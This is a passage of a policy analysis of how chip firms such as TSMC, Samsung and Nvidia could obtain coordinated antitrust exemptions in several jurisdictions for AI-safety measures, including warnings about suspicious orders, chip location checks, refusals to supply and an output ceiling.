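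Pax Silica would be a poor place to seek approval, though. Its delegates come from foreign, trade and digital ministries, which cannot bind a competition authority. A refusal to supply (term C) or a ceiling on output (term D) would contradict its purpose of expanding the AI industry. Beijing also objects to the initiative. The day after the San Francisco signing, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised closed and exclusive groups in AI. Presenting the agreement as a Pax Silica project would strengthen the argument for using China's countersanctions law against the firms.

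Some of the same governments have signed a document that does deal with safety, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The declaration, dated 9 November 2026, covers misalignment and loss of control. It supports AI companies sharing information with each other about serious incidents, and says the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The signatories are nine governments, including Japan and the Netherlands, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, the EU, South Korea and Taiwan did not sign, and neither did any chip firm. The declaration does not mention competition law either.

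The governments in the Paris group could define which dangers justify a warning, and the Pax Silica group could work out how suppliers recognise a suspicious order. Japan and the Netherlands belong to both groups and could carry drafts between them. The competition authorities would still have to decide for themselves.

### How the six designs compare

The table scores each design on how well it protects the firms, how quickly it could work, how easily governments could withdraw it and whether Taiwan could take part. The scores are judgments based on the laws and precedents already described.

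| Design | Public enforcement | Private damages | Speed | Withdrawal | Taiwan's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open US exemption | Good in the US, none abroad | Good in the US, none abroad | Slow | Hard without an expiry date | Easy; Taiwan need do nothing |
| Reciprocal exemption | Good abroad only if countries must match it | Good abroad only if countries must match it | Slow; very slow if countries must match it | Hard, but one country's repeal could expose its firms | Possible by statute |
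| Parallel authorisations | Good where available | Good where available | Months in Taiwan, unpredictable in the EU | Moderate | Easy |
| Coordinated comfort letters | Fair | Poor | Weeks in Japan, longer elsewhere | Easy | Easy |
| Mutual recognition | Good if legislatures adopt it | Good if legislatures adopt it | Very slow | Hard | Difficult |
| Treaty with orders | Good for ordered conduct | Good for ordered conduct | Very slow outside a crisis | Depends on the treaty | Probably by matching orders only |

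An exemption that is easy to withdraw helps the public, since an authority can respond if the firms start discussing prices. But it also makes the firms less willing to invest. Adding hardware to a chip takes years of design work, and Nvidia might hesitate to start if South Korea's competition authority could end the project with a single letter.

Comfort letters also leave firms exposed to potentially large damages, even when the feature they agree on is cheap. If the location check cost $100 per accelerator and the firms sold 10 million accelerators a year, buyers would pay $1 billion a year more. To recover that money, buyers would have to prove that the agreement was unlawful, which would be difficult for an open standard, but a US court would triple any damages they won.

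For the warnings and the location check, the best available option is probably coordinated letters and a formal approval in Taiwan. The ceiling would need a treaty with orders, and so would the refusal to supply unless the firms redrafted it heavily. Neither belongs in the same application as the milder terms, because an official who reads about the ceiling will view the location check more skeptically.

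### A filing path for warnings and location checks

The firms should first put the two terms into separate contracts, so that an authority can reject one without stopping the other. They should also split the location check into an open technical specification that any chipmaker may use and a promise to fit the feature to every chip. The promise carries most of the legal risk.

They could then approach the authorities in this order:

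| Month | Step | Time for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confidential talks with all five authorities, with waivers so that officials can compare notes | No fixed time |
| 2 | Formal consultation in Japan on both contracts | Normally 30 days |
| 3 | Application in Taiwan for the location check, with Japan's answer attached | Three months, extendable once |
| 3 | Requests for letters in Washington, Brussels and Seoul | Often months in the US; none guaranteed in the EU |
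| On signing | US notification of the joint research | Takes effect within 30 days |

The firms should not file in Japan until the informal talks suggest a favourable answer, because Japan publishes its answer. They probably do not need to apply in Taiwan for the warnings.

The American notification would use the 1993 act. The act treats joint research on the location check as a joint venture, and its conditions about factories and foreign firms do not apply to research. However, Congress excluded agreements that restrict or require production outside the venture, so the limit on damages would not cover the promise to fit the check to every chip. If a standards organisation developed the specification, the act would limit the damages owed by the organisation, but not those owed by chip firms that take part and stand to benefit. The agencies must also publish the names of the parties and the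 general subject, usually within 30 days, so the other four authorities should already have the file by then.

If Congress passed the Schiff-Banks bill in the meantime, the firms could exchange warnings without notifying the US government, because the bill's notice rule covers only agreements to delay or limit AI.

#### Common conditions

Every filing should contain the same conditions, and if one authority asks for a stricter condition, the firms should adopt it everywhere. Running five versions of one warning system would be expensive and would make mistakes more likely.

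The exemption should cover only AI accelerators, the memory and foundry work that go into them, and the tools for making them. A warning would state why an order looks suspicious, without recommending any action. Micron, AMD and any other supplier that could lawfully take part should be able to join on the same terms. A buyer should be able to learn of a warning and correct it, unless a government asks the firms to keep it secret because of an investigation.

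All the permissions should end on the same date, perhaps after three years. This is shorter than Taiwan's five-year limit and would let the authorities examine how the permissions had worked before renewing them. Chips already sold would keep the feature, so the contract should say who may still use it after the permissions end.

Government observers should attend the meetings and read the minutes. A Taiwanese official could attend as an expert from the competition authority, without raising the question of diplomatic recognition. But an independent private body should run the system, because the Schiff-Banks exemption would not protect a foreign government agency.

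The ban on exchanging prices or capacity needs more careful design than the other conditions, because orders are often suspicious because of their size. Suppose the independent body sends a warning when an unknown buyer orders enough high-bandwidth memory for 5,000 accelerators. A front company orders enough for 3,000 from Samsung and the same from SK Hynix. Neither supplier would notice anything suspicious, but the body adds the orders together and warns both suppliers without disclosing the total.

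Even this tells Samsung something about its rivals' sales. Samsung knows that its own order was for 3,000, so if size is the only possible reason for a warning, it can infer that its rivals sold the buyer enough for at least 2,000 more. The body can make this inference less certain by also issuing warnings for other reasons, such as a false address, without telling suppliers which reason applied. The warnings would then be less informative, and each supplier would have to make its own enquiries before deciding whether to sell.

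#### If one authority refuses

No obligation should take effect until the authorities have answered or an agreed waiting period has passed. If an authority refuses, the firms' response should depend on which authority it was.

If Taiwan rejected the location check, TSMC and Samsung could not promise each other to make only chips that include it. But Nvidia could still ask TSMC to build the check into its chips, because the ban on concerted action does not cover a foundry's contract with its customer. Most accelerators would then still have the check. AMD or Google could voluntarily add it too, using the open specification.

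If South Korea objected to the warnings, Samsung and SK Hynix could report suspicious orders to the independent body without receiving anything back. They would then learn nothing about each other, but they might sell to a buyer that everyone else had been warned about. The Korean government could prevent this by contacting each company separately. An objection to the location check would matter less because the memory makers do not design accelerators. Samsung's foundry, however, would have to drop its promise.

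The European Commission is more likely to stay silent than to refuse. If it stays silent, the firms could proceed on their lawyers' assessment, since an agreement that meets the four conditions is valid without a Commission decision. An objection would be much more serious. The firms could then leave European orders out of the warning system, which might remove enough of the effect in Europe. They could not do the same with the location check, because Nvidia sells the same chips worldwide, so they would have to drop the promise and publish only the specification.

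If Japan refused, the refusal would mainly affect Tokyo Electron, which could withdraw without stopping either term, but the published answer would complicate the applications elsewhere. If the US Justice Department rejected either contract, the firms would face triple damages in the country with the most buyers, so they should suspend that contract until they had repaired it or Congress had acted.

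## The case for and against coordinated exemptions

Coordinated exemptions would matter most for the parts of the sample agreement that governments are least likely to approve. The warnings about suspicious orders (term A) and the common location check (term B) are probably already lawful in most places, so letters from the authorities might be enough. The refusal to supply (term C) and the ceiling on output (term D) would need exemptions. But these two terms would hurt buyers far more than the first two, and a government that wanted either measure could order it directly.

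The argument for coordinated exemptions has four premises:

1. Some safety measures work only if the chip firms act together.
2. The firms will not act together while they risk prosecution and lawsuits.
3. A US exemption would leave most of that risk in place.
4. Matching exemptions elsewhere would remove the remaining risk at an acceptable cost.

Foreign governments would also have to agree, and none of the four premises gives them a reason to. The table gives separate judgments on each point for the milder and the stricter terms.

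| | Warnings and location check (A and B) | Refusal to supply and ceiling (C and D) |
|---|---|---|
| The firms must act together | True of the warnings, partly true of the location check | Doubtful, since governments could give orders |
| Legal risk stops them | Partly true | True, but other obstacles would remain |
| A US exemption leaves most of the risk | Mostly false | Probably false, but enough risk remains to deter the firms |
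| Matching exemptions are worth the cost | Probably true | Arguable for a redrafted refusal, false for the ceiling |
| Other governments would agree | Likely | Unlikely without large concessions |

### Whether the firms have to act together

AI developers might slow down if they could verify that their rivals were slowing down too. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Chip firms could help with verification because they know how many accelerators they have delivered and to whom. They would have to combine their records, since a buyer can spread its orders over several suppliers.

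But a narrow supply chain can also make an agreement unnecessary. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, so it could shut out most buyers by itself. Its main reason for wanting Samsung to promise the same would be commercial rather than technical, to avoid losing business to a competitor. Nvidia could also add a location check to its chips without any promise from other firms. A common specification would still help, because inspectors could then check Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's chips in the same way.

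Some critics want governments to set the rules instead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that AI needs regulation but that Washington should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find that several layers of the AI industry are highly concentrated, and they expect rules set in advance to work better than later antitrust cases.

The US government has already restrained AI developers individually. According to the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's flagship models, Mythos and Fable, were offline for 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on them after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and to report malicious activity. Neither case required an agreement between competitors,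 so the companies did not need an antitrust exemption.

However, Washington was dealing with American companies. No government has the same power over TSMC, Samsung and ASML at once, and American orders can antagonise allies. In June, MLex (2026) reported that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, saw US moves to block access to Anthropic's product as evidence that Europe needed technological sovereignty.

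The difficulty of getting several governments to act is a good reason to let suppliers exchange warnings in the meantime. It is a weaker reason to let suppliers decide who may buy accelerators, or how many the world should have, because voters cannot remove TSMC's board the way they can remove a government that sets a bad limit.

### Whether legal risk is what stops them

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation. Lawfare similarly argues that a cautious company may hold back merely because it thinks enforcers might act. Both articles concern AI developers, but Samsung and SK Hynix have even more reason for caution because they have paid cartel fines before.

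The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competitors who slow or coordinate the release of AI for safety reasons need special protection. Six of the seven answers it quoted opposed a formal exemption, although most of them wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and that prompt replies from the agencies might reassure companies. Another suggested working through a standards organisation. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not put safety first.

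One of the six experts also objected to how the Chamber framed the question, saying that agencies should not weigh harm to competition against safety benefits at all. The *Professional Engineers* judgment arguably forbids such weighing, and companies would soon ask for the same treatment for other social goals.

The firms can defend the warnings and the location check without that kind of weighing, by arguing that neither does much harm to competition. That argument is hard to make for the refusal to supply, and they cannot make it for the ceiling. The panel's confidence in existing law therefore supports only the milder terms. It is also limited evidence for foreign chip firms, because the Chamber asked about AI developers and US law.

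US antitrust enforcers have not ruled out cooperation on AI safety. In September, Law360 reported that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The chip firms could describe the milder terms to the agencies without waiting for Congress.

Even complete immunity might not persuade the firms to sign the refusal to supply, because they would still lose customers. TSMC and Samsung might be glad to sign the ceiling, but that would not show that it made anyone safer. If the ceiling cut output by 20% and prices rose by 30%, the chipmakers' revenue would rise by 4%, and they would have fewer chips to make. ASML would probably lose orders for machines.

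### How much risk a US exemption would leave

The EU shows no sign of relaxing its rules to match a decision in Washington. In March, MLex quoted Ribera as saying Europe would "stand firm" against any challenge to its "sovereign right to regulate". In September, she promised that EU antitrust rules would apply equally to all companies, wherever they come from (Hirst, 2026, *EU competition chief promises 'sharp' antitrust enforcement with new guidelines*).

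Even so, a US exemption could remove most of the financial risk, because American courts triple damages. Suppose the ceiling costs European users €10 billion a year and American buyers €20 billion. After tripling, the American claims for each year would be €60 billion, compared with €10 billion in Europe. A US exemption that covered the ceiling would remove six-sevenths of the combined €70 billion.

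The third premise is therefore probably wrong as it stands. But the remaining €10 billion would be enough to deter ASML, even without counting European fines and the threat of prison in South Korea. It would be more accurate to say that a US exemption leaves enough risk to stop the firms. That is true of the ceiling and probably of the refusal to supply, which would be hard to defend under most of the foreign laws.

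For the milder terms, the main legal danger is in the United States. If independent staff filter the warnings properly, buyers should pay nothing extra, and foreign authorities would have little to object to. The location check would cost buyers little, and they would have a weak claim against an open standard. The Schiff-Banks bill would remove that US danger for the warnings, but probably not for the promise to fit the location check to every chip.

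### Whether the cost is acceptable

Matching exemptions might not remove all the remaining risk. In *Tetra Pak* (1990), the EU's General Court held that an exemption for an agreement does not protect a dominant company from the separate ban on abuse of dominance. New EU guidelines on such abuse came into force in early September, according to Hirst. Governments that wanted to protect a refusal to supply would therefore also have to address the rules on single-firm conduct, at least for TSMC and ASML.

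Exemptions also harm buyers and the companies they shut out. American officials have focused on the motives of the companies asking for them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. The Trump administration's charge of "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors, is similar. According to Law360, the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

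Critics outside the administration share this suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In a shorter newsletter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that the company has not delayed its stock market flotation. He also argues that independent monitoring has little effect unless serious government penalties back it, as they do in bank supervision.

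A company can consistently ask for both regulation and an exemption, because it might want permanent rules and permission to cooperate until they arrive. Mixed motives do not settle whether a proposal is justified, since a measure can both protect the public and enrich the company that proposes it.

Officials could test the firms' sincerity by attaching conditions that remove the profit. For example, the two developers would take the same evaluation as everyone else, and the chipmakers would pay any extra margin they earned because of the ceiling into a public fund. That margin would be difficult to measure, but if the coalition rejected the idea outright, it would confirm Ferguson's doubts.

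These critics mostly write about developers who want to slow down together. Their objection is weaker for warnings, which give the firms little to gain, but stronger for the location check, because incumbents can write a standard that favors them. One of the Chamber's experts warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. An open specification that AMD helps to write would answer most of that concern.

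A request would also come at a bad time for Nvidia. If the company signed, some of the officials reading the request would already be examining its market power. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes a US Justice Department inquiry into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. European regulators are examining Nvidia's pledge to keep the platform open to other companies' chips, and ten civil society groups have asked for a full investigation. The same article cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who find that market power in AI lowers the wages of displaced workers and raises the price of AI.

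### Pacing and competition in Brussels

Ribera's objection is more basic than doubt about the companies' motives. She argued in a speech in New York on 17 September that competition itself reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360. In an extract published by the European Commission, she called antitrust enforcement the "first line of defence" in keeping markets open, and said that fast-moving digital markets also need rules set in advance.

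Competition probably reduces some of the risks. If customers can switch, a developer whose product leaks their data will lose business, and no single company can decide what AI may be used for. Competition does much less to prevent a catastrophe that would harm everyone, because a customer who buys from a reckless developer bears only a tiny part of the danger. Competition may even increase the danger. Amodei argues that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety, and Karpf, who distrusts him, agrees.

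The day before Ribera's speech, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she said company leaders were telling her it was time to slow down on self-improving models. Soares and Jahangir interviewed the campaigner Cori Crider, who complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale. According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), von der Leyen plans to meet the main developers to support "ongoing industry efforts" to pace development. Two days after the speech, the *Buist* plaintiffs sued four of those developers over an alleged slowdown pact.

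The two positions are compatible if public authorities set the pace of AI development. Ribera said in Berlin in March that competition enforcement can complement political priorities, but that parliaments decide those priorities and the trade-offs between them. On that view, the EU could limit dangerous training by law and still prosecute companies that privately agreed on limits.

Von der Leyen's and Ribera's priorities would conflict if developers or chip firms asked the Commission to approve a private agreement to slow down. Von der Leyen might want to help, while Ribera's officials would have to apply Article 101. Both would have a say, because the commissioners take formal decisions together. The warnings and an open location standard should satisfy both of them. The ceiling would still have to meet the conditions of Article 101(3), even with political support for a slower pace. The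 companies also could not treat an invitation to a meeting as permission, since EU law protects a company's expectations only when an authority has given it precise assurances.

### Why other governments would agree

The two milder terms would require little of a foreign government. Its chip firms would lose only the suspicious orders they chose to refuse, and refusing them might spare the government an embarrassing discovery about where their chips had gone. The Commission already plans to work with partners on AI verification and early warning, and the two terms would be useful for both. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could also help design a tracking system instead of having to adopt one written in Washington.

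The stricter terms would hurt these governments much more. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose sales to the refused buyers, and China could retaliate against their factories and offices there. Taiwan has another reason to hesitate. Many people there believe that the world's dependence on its chips gives other countries a reason to defend it, and a ceiling might encourage those countries to build factories outside Taiwan.

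The Schiff-Banks bill is framed around American companies and rivalry with China, so it gives foreign governments little help in defending at home a policy of their firms giving up sales. For example, a Korean minister would have to explain why Samsung should turn away customers under a scheme that Congress designed to help American developers.

Europe's interests are mixed. Von der Leyen said Europe does not need to develop the most advanced AI to gain the most from it, so a limit on the largest training runs might not trouble her. But a ceiling would also cover the accelerators that hospitals and factories need to run AI. One researcher quoted by Soares and Jahangir says the planned Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple computing capacity within the EU. In Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), an EU envoy says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch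 up with the United States and China. A worldwide ceiling would make that much harder, because American developers already own large numbers of chips.

Europe might see an advantage in a chip agreement because it has ASML. Such an agreement would give it more say over the pace of AI than it could get through its own developers. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that sceptics in the European Parliament doubted Europe's influence because most leading developers are based elsewhere.

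#### What Washington could offer

The US government could make its most valuable offers by changing its own export policy. The Dutch and Japanese governments would be interested in an exception from the MATCH Act for countries that joined the safety agreement. Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to send chipmaking equipment to their factories in China, and the South Korean government would welcome longer licences. But if the US threatened new controls just to bargain them away, the European Commission might see this as the kind of pressure that Ribera has promised to resist.

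Access to American AI might matter as much. Ribera complained in June about the United States blocking an Anthropic product, and a promise not to cut off allies would address that complaint directly. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) warned of "dangerous dependencies" in the context of Chinese raw materials, and Europe could worry about American models for the same reason.

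Under the ceiling, governments could reserve a share of the permitted accelerators for each region. If Europe bought 15% of accelerators before the agreement, it could be guaranteed 15% afterwards. This would protect European buyers from being served last, but it would not let Europe catch up. Governments could also compensate firms that lose orders. A levy of $300 on each of 10 million accelerators a year would raise $3 billion annually, although buyers would probably pay part of it.

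Rewriting the bill to define risks by conduct, without naming China, would cost no money. Foreign governments would find that version easier to defend, and Beijing would have a weaker case for countersanctions. The difficulty would be passing it in Congress, where rivalry with China is probably the bill's best selling point.

These offers could persuade a government to change its law, but a competition authority cannot approve an illegal agreement just because its country got a good trade deal. The legislatures of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could each pass a special exemption. No legislature can grant an exemption from Article 101, so in Europe an offer helps legally only if it changes the effects of the agreement. Reserving accelerators for European buyers would count towards the fair share of the benefits that consumers must receive, but easier export licences for ASML would not, because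 they would benefit one of the firms making the agreement.
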